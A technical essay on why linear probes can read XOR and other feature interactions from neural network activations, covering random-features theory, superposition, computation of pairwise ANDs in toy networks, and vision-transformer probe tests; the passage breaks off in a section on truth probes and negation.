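A random-features model is a layer of neurons with fixed random weights, followed by a linear readout. Training adjusts only the readout, so probing an untrained network amounts to fitting such a model. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019) traces the idea to the random connections in Rosenblatt's perceptron, a learning machine from the 1950s.

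If the neurons receive only the two features a and b, the formula for a single neuron gives the coefficient of ab in ReLU(pa + qb) as half the smaller of |p| and |q|, with a sign that depends on the signs of p and q. With random weights, this coefficient is almost never zero and varies from neuron to neuron. A few random neurons are usually enough to give α, β and γ independent directions, so a linear probe can read XOR.

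Products of two features are harder to read when the neurons also receive many other features. If a neuron without a constant term gives k features equal weight, the coefficient of each pair's product is about 0.8/√k times that of a single feature. This ratio is roughly a quarter for ten features and a fortieth for a thousand.

The number of products also grows quickly, since d features form d(d - 1)/2 pairs. If all combinations of values are equally common, the products are uncorrelated with one another. Linear readouts of N neurons can then explain a fraction of each product's variance, and these fractions add up to at most N. For example, 100 features form 4,950 products, so 1,000 neurons can explain at most about 20% of a product's variance on average.

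*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) proved a sharper result for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. If there are d inputs and fewer than about d² random neurons, a linear readout does no better than a constant guess on any function without a linear part, such as a product of two inputs. The same is true with fewer than about d² training examples, even if the number of neurons is unlimited. In simulations with 20 to 100 inputs, random neurons did no better than a constant guess on a function that adds the squares of some inputs and subtracts the squares of others. If the neurons' weights can be chosen instead of being random, about d neurons are enough for the same function.

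Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*, extended the theory to inputs of +1 and -1. They found that the number of neurons or the number of examples, whichever is smaller, limits what can be learned. With 100 features, reading products of pairs would take on the order of 10,000 neurons and 10,000 examples. The theorems give growth rates, so the exact numbers could differ by a constant factor.

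A product of three features requires about d³ of each, or a million for 100 features. So in untrained networks, accidental interactions are harder to read when they involve more features, as Shah hypothesized for language models.

### Repeated inputs and the shuffled Llama 2

The researcher Fabien Roger tested products directly and reported the results in a comment on Marks's post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. He passed vectors of +1 and -1 entries through ten random ReLU layers with skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output. The features were the entries of the input vector. XOR was readable when the vector consisted of many copies of a shorter vector, but not when all the entries were independent.

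The counting argument explains the difference. Suppose the input vectors have 1,000 entries and the activations have 1,000 coordinates. If the entries are independent, there are 499,500 pairwise products, and a linear readout can explain, on average, at most 0.2% of a product's variance. If the vector instead holds 100 copies of each of ten features, there are only 45 products of distinct features. A neuron's weights on the 100 copies of a feature add up to a single weight, so each neuron behaves as if it had ten inputs.

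This doesn't necessarily conflict with Marks's result that shuffling the weights of Llama 2 made XOR unreadable. His statements varied in their cities and countries as well as in the name and the word "not". A shuffled network represents each city as an unrelated random vector, so the neurons at the full stop receive many independent inputs. By the d² rule, his roughly 2,400 training examples were also only enough for the products of about 50 independent inputs. Roger thought language models often encode a feature redundantly, but was unsure whether they do so enough to make XOR readable by accident.

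Random neurons do not explain why linear probes recovered XOR so much better from the trained Llama 2 than from the untrained one. Training may have strengthened the interaction itself, or it may have copied the name and the negation into so many directions that ordinary neurons combined them as a by-product.

### Three tests for a linear world model

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, apply the random-features argument to probes for single factors, such as the position of an object in an image. They prove that enough random neurons make any sufficiently smooth factor linearly readable. The proof writes the factor as an average, over all possible random neurons, of each neuron's output times a suitable weight. Approximating this average with d random neurons gives an expected squared error of at most K²R²/d, where K is the largest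 output a neuron can have and R measures how large the weights must be. For a product of two inputs out of many, R² grows roughly with the square of the number of inputs, which agrees with Ghorbani and colleagues' threshold.

Because a good probe score requires so little, Kutluozen and colleagues define a stricter condition. A network has a linear world model of the factors z if its activation f is

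f = Wz + μ + ε

where the residual ε is uncorrelated with the factors and has little variance compared with Wz. The factors must therefore account for most of the variation in the activations, which means that they must be salient as well as readable.

For two balanced features a and b, the columns of W are α and β. The interaction abγ is part of the residual because ab is uncorrelated with both a and b. If α, β and γ are perpendicular and have equal length, and nothing else varies, a and b explain only two thirds of the variance, even though a linear probe reads each of them perfectly. An interaction therefore counts against a linear world model of a and b unless the researcher adds ab to the list of factors.

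The first of their three tests reverses the probe and predicts the activations from the factors. Reverse R² is the share of the activations' variance that this linear prediction explains. Suppose an activation has 100 coordinates with equal variance, where two contain the factors and the other 98 contain unrelated quantities. A linear probe recovers the factors exactly, so the ordinary, forward R² is 1, but reverse R² is 0.02. With r independent factors, reverse R² cannot exceed the share of variance in the top r principal components, so networks can be compared against that ceiling.

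A second test checks whether the factors line up with those leading components. It keeps the top r components, rescales them to equal variance, and measures the average share of that variance the factors explain.

The remaining test is to train a probe on images in one visual style and apply it to images in another. Neuroscientists use a similar test on recordings from animal brains.

Kutluozen and colleagues consider high values on all three scores necessary for a linear world model, but not proof of one.

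### A simulation with two factors

The first networks tested were small. A fixed set of 256 random cosine waves turned two numbers between -1 and 1 into a longer vector, which was the input to a two-layer ReLU network. Some networks kept their random weights, while others were trained to output the two numbers, with or without weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

The forward R² of the untrained networks reached about 1 at a width of roughly 100 neurons. From then on it could not distinguish them from trained ones. Reverse R² did so at every width. At a width of 1,024, the results were:

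| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Variance in the top two components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | about 1 | about 0.2 | 25% |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | 80% |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 99.6% |

Weight decay probably pushes the factors into the directions with the most variance, because reading a factor from a direction with little variance takes large weights.

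Kutluozen and colleagues plotted the two decoded numbers against the largest remaining direction of variation. The points lay on a flat plane for the network trained with weight decay and on a saddle for the untrained network. Plotting the product of two coordinates as height also gives a saddle, so much of the remaining variation in the untrained network resembles an interaction. The team did not train probes for the product, but the random-features argument predicts that a linear probe could recover it too.

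A width of 100 was enough because there were only two factors, so it doesn't indicate how wide a random network must be when hundreds of features vary at once.

The other two tests distinguished trained from untrained networks less clearly at large widths. The untrained network's score for alignment with the leading components rose from 0.16 at width 4 to 0.71 at width 1,024. The transfer test trained the probe on pairs of numbers near the centre of the square and tested it on pairs further out, instead of on a different style. Wide untrained networks did almost as well on this test as trained ones.

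### Six pretrained vision transformers

For larger models, Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World, a collection of 20,000 computer-drawn scenes, each with four people and two animals. A program draws scenes of the same kind in two styles, underwater and Wild West. The factors are the 12 position coordinates of the people and animals.

They tested six vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. The four DINO models learned from images without labels, DeiT learned to classify images, and CLIP learned to match images with captions. Each cell below gives the pretrained model's score, followed by the score of a randomly initialised copy. The last column gives the correlation between predicted and true positions after a change of style.

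| Model | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Alignment with leading components | Transfer between styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2, base | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
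| DeiT, base | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP, base | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

The untrained copies do surprisingly well on the ordinary probe. Among the DINOv3 models, their forward R² rises as the activations grow from 384 to 768 to 1,024 coordinates, as the random-features argument predicts. A fixed penalty on the probe's weights lowers the scores of untrained copies more than those of pretrained models, because the untrained copies' activations vary much less. With such a penalty, the untrained base DINOv3 scored 0.33 instead of 0.66.

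Training made the positions far more salient, but they still reached only 26% to 38% of the ceiling, compared with 4% or 5% in the untrained copies. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that pretrained models lie between a random network and a linear world model. Positions could be read more accurately from the larger DINOv3 models, even though they accounted for less of the variance in those models, perhaps because larger models encode more other things.

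A comparison with raw pixels makes the role of training less clear. On shrunken images, with no network, forward R² was 0.995 and reverse R² was 0.17, or 42% of the ceiling. The pretrained models thus did better than random networks but not better than raw pixels. They might still transfer between styles better than pixels do, but the pixel comparison did not test this. Even on transfer, an untrained CLIP did almost as well as the pretrained one.

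Results on simpler images confirm that a high reverse R² is not a sign of learning. On dSprites, which shows one white shape on a black background, the pretrained base DINOv3 scored 0.09 and its untrained copies scored 0.61. When only a single object varies, its position and size account for much of the variation in the pixels, and therefore also in the activations of an untrained network that stays close to its input. On CelebA, the dataset of faces that He and colleagues used for erasure, the pretrained models scored higher. The 40 labelled attributes accounted for 28% to 36% of the ceiling in these models, compared with 7% to 11% in untrained ones.

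An earlier dataset of cartoon faces contains a test that bears directly on interactions. Each image shows two faces with independent attributes, and the probe must report, for example, the mouth width of the face on the left. Let m₁ and m₂ be the two widths, and let s be +1 if the first face is on the left and -1 otherwise. The answer is

(m₁ + m₂)/2 + s(m₁ - m₂)/2

The second term is an interaction between the order of the faces and the difference between them. A probe that read only the first term would reach an R² of 0.5. The pretrained DINOv3 scored below about 0.45 on every attribute, so its scores are no evidence that a linear probe could read the interaction.

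### What the tests cannot detect

Reverse R² depends on how the researcher codes the factors. Suppose a network arranges an angle θ on a circle, as (cos θ, sin θ), much as language models arrange the days of the week. For the same activations, reverse R² is 3/π², or about 0.30, if the factor is the number θ between -π and π, and 1 if the factors are cos θ and sin θ. More generally, a network can encode a factor faithfully along a curved surface and still score low. In two of the six pairings of a transformer with a simple image dataset, changing the coding reversed whether the pretrained or the untrained model scored higher.

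Reverse R² and alignment with the leading components also underrate factors in directions with little variance, even if the network relies on them. When a score is low, the rest of the activation could consist of interactions among the chosen factors, curvature or unrelated features, and the score does not distinguish between them. One could measure the share of interactions by adding products of the factors as predictors and recording how much reverse R² rises, but Kutluozen and colleagues did not do this.

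### Unseen combinations of features

Conversely, a linear probe can fail even when activations are exact sums of feature vectors. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) examined this failure under superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The paper shares an author with the work on vision transformers.

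Suppose three factors, z₁, z₂ and z₃, have values between 0 and 1 and directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (-1, -1), and only two of them are active at a time. The probe is trained to classify whether z₁ is above 0.5, using data in which z₁ and z₃ are never active together.

| Active factors | Activation | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ and z₂ | (z₁, z₂) | training |
| z₂ and z₃ | (-z₃, z₂ - z₃) | training |
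| z₁ and z₃ | (z₁ - z₃, -z₃) | testing |

A probe that thresholds the first coordinate at 0.5 classifies all the training data correctly. On the test data, that coordinate is z₁ - z₃, so a large z₃ can keep it below 0.5 even when z₁ is above 0.5. If z₁ and z₃ are both spread evenly, the probe misses three quarters of the cases in which z₁ is above 0.5. The non-linear formula z₁ = x₁ + max(0, -x₁, -x₂) works for all three combinations, where x₁ and x₂ are the first and second coordinates.

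These activations contain only main effects with overlapping directions, and no interaction. So if a probe for one feature fails to transfer from inputs without a second feature to inputs with it, that failure alone does not show that the two features interact.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared linear probes with sparse autoencoders and sparse coding, two methods for finding a few active factors behind each activation. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a dictionary of directions and an encoder that estimates the active factors in a single pass. Sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for each activation to find a small set of factor values that reproduces that activation.

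In simulations with 50 to 10,000 factors, sparse coding with the true dictionary reached an accuracy of about 0.97 on unseen combinations. With a learned dictionary, it scored 0.92 for up to 500 factors, against 0.83 for a linear probe, but it did worse than the probe when there were many more factors. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over a linear probe at any size. The vectors in their dictionaries pointed in the wrong directions, and replacing the encoder with sparse coding did not help.

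The evidence from language models is weaker because no public dataset withholds known combinations of concepts. Tests with Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, used ordinary classification tasks, which don't measure performance on unseen combinations. Sparse coding averaged 95.8% on these tasks, linear probes 95.6% and sparse autoencoders 94.6%.

Kutluozen and colleagues tested probes on vision models, holding out half the combinations of two factors in the simple image datasets. Probes on the base DINOv3 did about as well on the held-out combinations as on the ones they were trained on. But each held-out combination had close neighbours in the training data, and there were few enough factors for each to have its own direction in the 768-dimensional space.

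## A small network trained to compute every pairwise AND

A few features can each have their own orthogonal direction in a 768-dimensional space, but their combinations soon outnumber the dimensions. One hundred binary features and their 4,950 pairwise products would need 5,050 orthogonal directions, nearly as many as the 5,120 dimensions of Llama 2 13B. If products of three or more features are included, N features would need 2ᴺ - 1 directions, so even thirteen features would need 8,191.

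A language model has to track far more than a hundred features, so it can't reserve a dimension for every pair. It can let directions overlap, but it also has a limited number of neurons to compute the combinations. Both limits are easiest to study in small networks, such as one that Adam Newgas trained to compute the AND of every pair of its inputs. A linear probe can also read XOR from that network, although Newgas didn't train it to compute XOR.

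### Superposition and interference

Superposition, in which features share dimensions by using overlapping directions, works best when most features are absent from any given input. Coding a present feature as 1 and an absent one as 0 is therefore convenient, because absent features then add nothing to the activation. In this coding, the AND of two features is their product, v₁v₂, and their XOR is v₁ + v₂ - 2v₁v₂.

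In the simplest case, two features share a single dimension, with h = v₁ - v₂. ReLU(h) returns v₁ and ReLU(-h) returns v₂, unless both features are present, in which case h is 0 and both readouts are wrong. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that as the two features become rarer, a ReLU readout comes closer to explaining all their variance. The best linear readout explains only half of the variance.

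The error that other features cause in a reading is called interference. Two random directions in 5,120 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.014, positive or negative. With ten other features present, their contributions partly cancel and typically add up to about 0.04, which is negligible next to a signal of 1. With 2,500 present, the typical error is 0.7, which makes a single reading nearly useless.

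### Which features get capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measured how much of a dimension each feature receives. If the network writes feature i along the vector wᵢ, the capacity of that feature is

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1, and a feature that the network ignores has a capacity of 0. Three vectors of length 1 at angles of 120° in a plane have dot products of -1/2, so each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions, and no arrangement can exceed that total.

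Training therefore has to divide a fixed amount of capacity among the features. Scherlis and colleagues show that, at the lowest loss, all features that share dimensions have the same marginal benefit, meaning that a little extra capacity for any of them would lower the loss by the same amount. Otherwise, moving capacity from one to another would lower the loss further. A feature keeps a dimension to itself if its marginal benefit is still above this shared level when it has the full dimension, and it gets no capacity if its marginal benefit is below that level even at zero capacity.

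Features share dimensions only if returns diminish, so that each further bit of capacity helps less than the last. Scherlis and colleagues worked this out for a network that must approximate a weighted sum of squares, Σ gᵢxᵢ², with too few neurons. The inputs xᵢ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and gᵢ is the importance of input i. If K is the average of xᵢ⁴ and K is above 3, the best allocation is

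Cᵢ = [(K - 1)gᵢ/λ - 2] / (K - 3)

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. The cut-off λ depends on the number of neurons. Inputs with an importance above λ get a full dimension, and those below 2λ/(K - 1) get none.

K measures sparsity here. An input that is non-zero one time in 5, always with the same magnitude, has K = 5, and the network does not represent it if its importance is below λ/2. If the input is non-zero only one time in 101, K is 101 and this threshold falls to λ/50, so many more inputs share dimensions. When K is 3 or less, as it is for normally distributed inputs, the network fully represents the most important inputs and does not represent the rest.

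One can treat the AND of two features as another feature and apply the same rule. A language model should then use capacity to represent "the first name is Michael and the last name is Jordan", which improves its predictions, but not the AND of "true" and "banana". However, the rule only describes which features lower the loss. A neuron that computes something useful also creates interactions that aren't useful, and these remain in the activations unless removing them lowers the loss.

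### How many features a linear probe can read

Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions a layer needs for linear probes to read all N features, whichever k are present. About k² log N dimensions are enough, and at least about (k²/log k)·log(N/k) are necessary even if each probe can use any weights. The same lower bound holds when the features are binary and a probe only has to classify them with a threshold. Non-linear decoding needs only about k log(N/k) dimensions.

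The k² factor comes from a worst-case bound on interference. To keep the total interference from k features below ε, the proof requires each pair of feature directions to overlap by less than ε/k. The largest overlap among N random directions in d dimensions is about √((log N)/d), and setting this equal to ε/k gives d of about k² (log N)/ε².

The probe's weight vector only needs a dot product near 1 with the feature's direction and near 0 with every other feature's direction. It doesn't have to point along the feature's direction, and Garg and colleagues construct cases in which the two are almost perpendicular. A probe's weights therefore don't necessarily show which direction the network uses to represent the feature.

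Worst cases may be rare. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes the set of active features, draws the directions at random and allows a small probability of failure. The interference then partly cancels, and about k log N dimensions suffice for N features with k active at once. For a million features with 10 active and errors below 1/2, the formula in Garg and colleagues' proof gives about 22,000 dimensions. Vompa's gives about 1,500, assuming a 1% failure rate and no other noise. Llama 2 13B has enough dimensions for Vompa's guarantee but not for Garg and colleagues'.

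The same formula shows how many dimensions superposition saves when the features include products. If 3 of 100 features are present, so are 3 of their 4,950 ANDs, which makes 6 active items out of 5,050. About 660 dimensions are then enough. If 10 features are present, so are 45 ANDs, and the formula gives about 6,100 dimensions. That is more than one per item, so superposition saves nothing even though only a tenth of the features are present.

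XORs are worse in this respect because many more of them are true at once. With 3 of 100 features present, 3 × 97 = 291 pairs have exactly one member present, so 291 XORs are true, compared with 3 ANDs. Storing only the single features and the ANDs keeps far fewer values active, and the readout can then compute each XOR as v₁ + v₂ - 2v₁v₂. But this formula combines the errors of three readings and doubles the error in the AND. If the three errors are independent and equally large, the error in the XOR is √6, or about 2.4, times the error in a single reading.

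### Computing takes more neurons than storing

These bounds assume that the features already exist and only need to be assigned directions. But a network must first compute an AND, which takes non-linear neurons. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) asked how many neurons are needed. In their Universal-AND problem, a layer receives N inputs of 0 or 1, at most k of which are 1. For every pair of inputs, some weighted sum of the layer's outputs must give their AND to within an error ε.

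The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, ReLU(v₁ + v₂ - 1), which requires 4,950 neurons for 100 inputs. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a small random subset of the inputs, with weights of 1 and a constant of -1. The neuron outputs 0 unless at least two inputs in its subset are active. To read the AND of v₁ and v₂, one averages the outputs of the neurons connected to both.

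For example, suppose that there are 1,000 neurons and that each connects to any given input with probability 0.1. About ten neurons connect to both v₁ and v₂. With three inputs active, their average output is about

- 1.1 if v₁ and v₂ are both active, since about one of the ten neurons also connects to the third active input
- 0.2 if only one of them is active
- 0.03 if neither is

A threshold between 0.2 and 1.1 usually gives the right answer. Each neuron helps compute many ANDs, and the readout works because the neurons connected to one pair share few other inputs.

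Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed k, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of log N. Their proof uses a multiple of log⁸N/ε² neurons, which is of little use for small networks, since log⁸100 is about 200,000 and 100 inputs have only 4,950 pairs. If the inputs arrive in superposition, the width grows roughly as √N. For a circuit with many layers, Hänni and colleagues add layers that remove accumulated errors, and the width grows roughly as N^(2/3).

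They also prove that a layer with random weights solves the problem. The readout adds the outputs of neurons where v₁ and v₂ have weights of the same sign and subtracts the outputs of those where the signs differ. When both inputs are active, weights of the same sign have a sum farther from zero, so the ReLU outputs in that group are larger on average. When either input is absent, the two groups have the same average output and cancel.

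This is compatible with the earlier results for untrained networks, where reading products of N features took on the order of N² random neurons, because those results concern inputs that all vary at once. When only k inputs are active, the noise in each neuron depends on k instead of N, so far fewer neurons are enough. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain the XORs that Marks found in Llama 2, and that a model may contain many readable combinations that later layers never use.

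Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, study a stricter task, in which the network's outputs must also be in superposition. They show that computing M features then takes at least about √(M log M) neurons, although storing them can take as few as about log M. Equivalently, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. They also construct a network that computes pairwise ANDs with about √M · log M neurons, so the lower bound is nearly tight.

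The proof counts possible tasks. Suppose a network must be able to compute any ordered list of 1,000 different ANDs, chosen from the 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs, and only its weights change from one list to another. There are about 2^12,100 such lists, so the weights must hold at least 12,100 bits. With 8 bits per weight, that is about 1,500 weights, and a square matrix of that size connects 39 neurons to 39 others. The limit allows for some errors and doesn't depend on the type of neuron.

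This limit does not apply to what linear probes can recover. Each combination gets its own probe, with one weight for every coordinate of the activation (5,120 in Llama 2 13B), and the network doesn't have to store these weights. Probes could therefore recover many more combinations from a layer than the network could compute and pass on.

How many neurons or dimensions a network needs also depends on how one counts errors. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a single layer of threshold neurons that computes Boolean functions from random, sparse features in superposition. They found that keeping the expected number of errors near zero can take more dimensions than getting every output right with high probability. Because many outputs rely on the same readings, one unlucky input can produce many errors at once. If one input in 1,000 caused 5,000 errors and the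 rest caused none, the average would be 5 errors per input, even though the layer got every output right for 99.9% of inputs.

### The circuit that training finds

None of these constructions shows what a network learns. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas trained a network on the Universal-AND problem with 100 inputs, exactly 3 of them active at once, and 1,000 ReLU neurons. A second, linear layer read out the AND of every pair. That layer had about 10 million weights, so the main limit was the number of neurons. Newgas kept the inputs and outputs separate rather than in superposition.

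When 3 inputs are active, 3 pairs have both members active, 291 have one and 4,656 have neither. A network that always output "false" would rarely be wrong. Newgas therefore weighted the loss so that the three cases counted equally, and also penalized large weights.

The network solved the problem by giving every neuron a substantial weight for every input, unlike the sparse construction. Within each neuron the weights took only two values, typically u = 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and l = -0.25 for the rest, in no discernible pattern. The average weight was close to zero, so the contributions of unrelated inputs tended to cancel.

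For any two inputs v₁ and v₂, the neurons fall into four classes. Class A has the weight u for both, B1 has u for v₁ and l for v₂, B2 has the reverse, and C has l for both. Of 1,000 neurons, about 562 are in class A, 188 in each of B1 and B2, and 62 in C. With a constant of 0.05 and no other input active, their outputs are as follows:

| Neuron class | Both active | Only v₁ active | Only v₂ active | Neither active |
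|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| B1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.05 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Combined as 4(A + C - B1 - B2) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The combination in the last row is exactly the AND. It has the same pattern of signs as the formula for the interaction vector γ, but it compares neurons with different weights instead of inputs with different values.

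The other active inputs add noise, but they do not bias the readout towards "yes" when the answer is "no". If v₂ is 0, its weight makes no difference, so A and B1 have the same average output, as do B2 and C, and the combination averages zero. The same holds if v₁ is 0. The readout reduces the remaining random error by averaging over the neurons in each class. With the typical weights above, v₁ and v₂ both 0, and three other inputs active, the standard deviation of the reading is about 0.12 for 1,000 neurons and 0.37 for 100.

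Newgas found the same design over almost the whole range of layer sizes, with more error in smaller layers. The network used this design even when it had enough neurons to compute each pair separately and solve the task perfectly.

He explains this by estimating the variance of the readout, which is proportional to k²/d for the dense circuit and k/(√d log²N) for the sparse construction, where k is the number of active inputs, N the total number of inputs and d the number of neurons. The dense circuit therefore has the lower error in large layers with few active inputs. This comparison is less informative for the network he trained, because the sparse construction would hardly be sparse at that size. It connects each neuron to a share log²N/√d of the inputs, which is about two thirds for 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons. The penalty on weights is a more direct explanation, since it favours spreading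 a computation over many small weights.

### Why the same neurons yield XOR

The outputs of the four classes are linearly independent, so a suitable weighted sum of them can produce any truth table for v₁ and v₂. With the values above, the formulas for v₁, AND and XOR are

- v₁ = 4A + (8/3)B1 - 4B2 - (8/3)C
- v₁ AND v₂ = 4A - 4B1 - 4B2 + 4C
- v₁ XOR v₂ = (20/3)B1 + (20/3)B2 - (40/3)C

Newgas's appendix swaps B1 and B2 in the first formula, which makes it the formula for v₂. The third formula, for XOR, follows from the others because XOR equals v₁ + v₂ - 2v₁v₂. Class A drops out of it because class A's output rises in equal steps of 0.1 as inputs become active, while XOR requires a response that rises and then falls.

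XOR is therefore readable, but it needs larger weights than v₁ because it relies most heavily on class C, the rarest. If each class's weight is spread evenly over its neurons, the squared length of the weight vector is 12.5 times as large for XOR as for v₁. Adding a constant to both readouts lowers the ratio to about 6.5. The larger weights also magnify noise in the neurons. Newgas uses penalised probes' preference for v₁ to explain why probes can still transfer across conditions. He notes that this preference can reverse for some proportions of u and l if the penalty is on absolute weights instead of squared weights.

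The two-valued weights aren't essential. When Newgas fixed the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, a similar pattern of readout weights emerged. Training the first layer as well lowered the loss only by a constant factor. He doubts that such clean two-valued weights will appear outside toy models, but he still expects a linear readout to recover, with some error, any Boolean function of sparse features stored in sufficiently random directions.

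The error grows quickly with the number of features in a combination. Three inputs divide the neurons into eight classes, and the rarest, with l for all three, contains only about 16 of 1,000 neurons. The readout then averages over fewer neurons, which is another reason higher-order interactions could become harder to read, as Shah postulated.

### When more inputs are active

The circuit depends on sparsity. The noise from other inputs grows as the square root of their number, while the shift that v₁ and v₂ cause in a neuron's input stays constant. The four classes therefore become more alike, and the readout needs weights that grow as √k to separate them.

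With 10 of the 100 inputs active, Newgas's networks began to learn other solutions, particularly when they had no more neurons than inputs. Some computed about 0.4(v₁ + v₂) for each pair, which gives 0.8 when both inputs are active, 0.4 when one is and 0 when neither is. If the loss weights these three cases equally, this is the best purely additive formula without a constant, because (2c - 1)² + c² has its minimum at c = 0.4. A threshold at 0.6 still identifies the AND, but the formula has no interaction term, so a linear probe could not read XOR from such outputs.

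In other networks, the first layer stayed at its random starting values and the network relied on the readout. With 50 inputs active and 100 neurons, the trained layer had no class C neurons, and its weights were spread more evenly instead of clustered around two values.

### Whether the loss rewards sharing

Training doesn't always lead a network to share neurons between functions. A toy model that Braun and colleagues proposed in 2025 seemed to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs with only 50 neurons, and it outperformed a network that computes only 50 of those functions. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) attributes this advantage to a flaw in the set-up. A connection that bypassed the neurons mixed the inputs into the target outputs, and the network scored well by fitting that mixture. The advantage disappeared when the mixing was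 removed.

*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) removed the connection and changed the loss. Under the usual squared error, the network computed half of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 functions about equally well, and its loss was about 1/28 of what it would have been if the network had ignored half of them.

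The exponent in the loss can change which solution is best. Suppose a network can either make an error of 1 on one function and none on another, or an error of 0.8 on each. The squared errors sum to 1 and 1.28, so squared error favours ignoring one function. The fourth powers sum to 1 and 0.82, so a fourth-power loss favours sharing. Every exponent above 2 that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried gave the shared solution.

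This network's code was sparse, unlike the one in *Compressed Computation*. Each input strongly activated 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, with weights of about 0.34, and had weights of about -0.02 to the others. Each neuron was in the codes of 10 to 12 inputs. When the researchers moved one input's neuron outputs to the neurons of another input with a code of the same size, the network's largest output always switched to the second input. Networks they built by hand from such codes came within about 12% of the trained network's loss.

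The two experiments differ in task, loss and number of neurons, so it is unclear which difference made one code dense and the other sparse. Both are consistent with the view of Scherlis and colleagues that the loss and the sparsity of the inputs determine whether features share neurons.

### How far this explains XORs in language models

Newgas's network supports the view that XORs in language models are by-products of neurons that compute useful ANDs. The large readout weights are consistent with the low salience of "Alice XOR not" in Marks's data. The dependence on sparsity might explain why XOR probes scored no more than 75% on Amazon reviews, since long and varied reviews probably activate more features than short statements about cities do.

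Going from the toy network to Llama 2 is still a large step. Newgas trained his readout on practically unlimited examples with independent inputs. Marks's probes had about 2,400 examples, and the features in his statements came from text. Even if a theorem shows that a good readout exists, logistic regression may not find it from so few examples.

Marks's probe could read XOR in the trained Llama 2 but not after he shuffled the weights. The toy network also doesn't explain this difference, because random neurons are enough for a probe to read XOR in the toy setting.

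It is also unknown how sparse the features of language models are. Hänni and colleagues say it is an open question whether even a significant fraction of them are sparse, and that features with more than two values may be common. One could test the explanation by adding unrelated content to Marks's statements and checking whether XOR becomes harder to read while the name and the negation stay readable.

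### Interactions in a network's output

Another line of research looks for interactions in what a network outputs. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts*, hide parts of an input, such as words or patches of an image, and record how the output changes. For two words, they calculate

I = f(both) - f(first only) - f(second only) + f(neither)

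where f is a score such as the log-odds of the correct answer. This is the interaction pattern again, applied to a single number. For larger sets of words, the formula continues with alternating signs, so that each set is credited only with what its smaller subsets do not explain. An input with n parts has 2ⁿ such terms, and together they reproduce the output for every way of hiding parts. The order of an interaction is the number of parts in it.

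These terms measure AND relations, but they can also express XOR. If the output is 1 when exactly one of two words is present and 0 otherwise, each word alone has an effect of 1, and their interaction is 0 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -2.

In several kinds of network trained on tables, text and images, most terms were close to zero, and a few accounted for nearly all of the output. Ren and colleagues also prove that high-order interactions are more sensitive to random disturbances. To see why, suppose an interaction is a product of several factors, and noise multiplies each factor by an independent random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.3. The product's standard deviation is then about 43% of its mean for two factors and 117% for ten.

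They conclude that Bayesian neural networks, whose weights are drawn at random from learned distributions, are less likely than ordinary networks to encode high-order interactions. In their experiments, such interactions were weaker in the Bayesian networks. Earlier work they cite found that high-order interactions generalise less well to new data.

The pattern resembles Shah's postulate that interactions weaken as they involve more features, but it concerns the parts of an input that affect the output. An XOR that the output doesn't depend on would not affect I, even if a linear probe could read it perfectly from the activations. A network's activations can therefore contain many combinations even if its output has few strong interactions.

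## True and false statements, with and without "not"

An interaction between two features can disturb a probe trained to find only one of them, if the other never changes in the training data. This often affects probes for truth, because researchers train them on plain statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and then want to use them on statements containing "not", on a model's answers or on its lies.

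### Training while the other feature stays constant

Let a be +1 for true statements and -1 for false ones, and let b be +1 for statements with "not" and -1 for those without. The average activation is again μ + aα + bβ + abγ. If no training statement contains "not", the average activations for true and false statements differ by 2(α - γ). The simplest linear probe uses half of this difference as its weights, w = α - γ.

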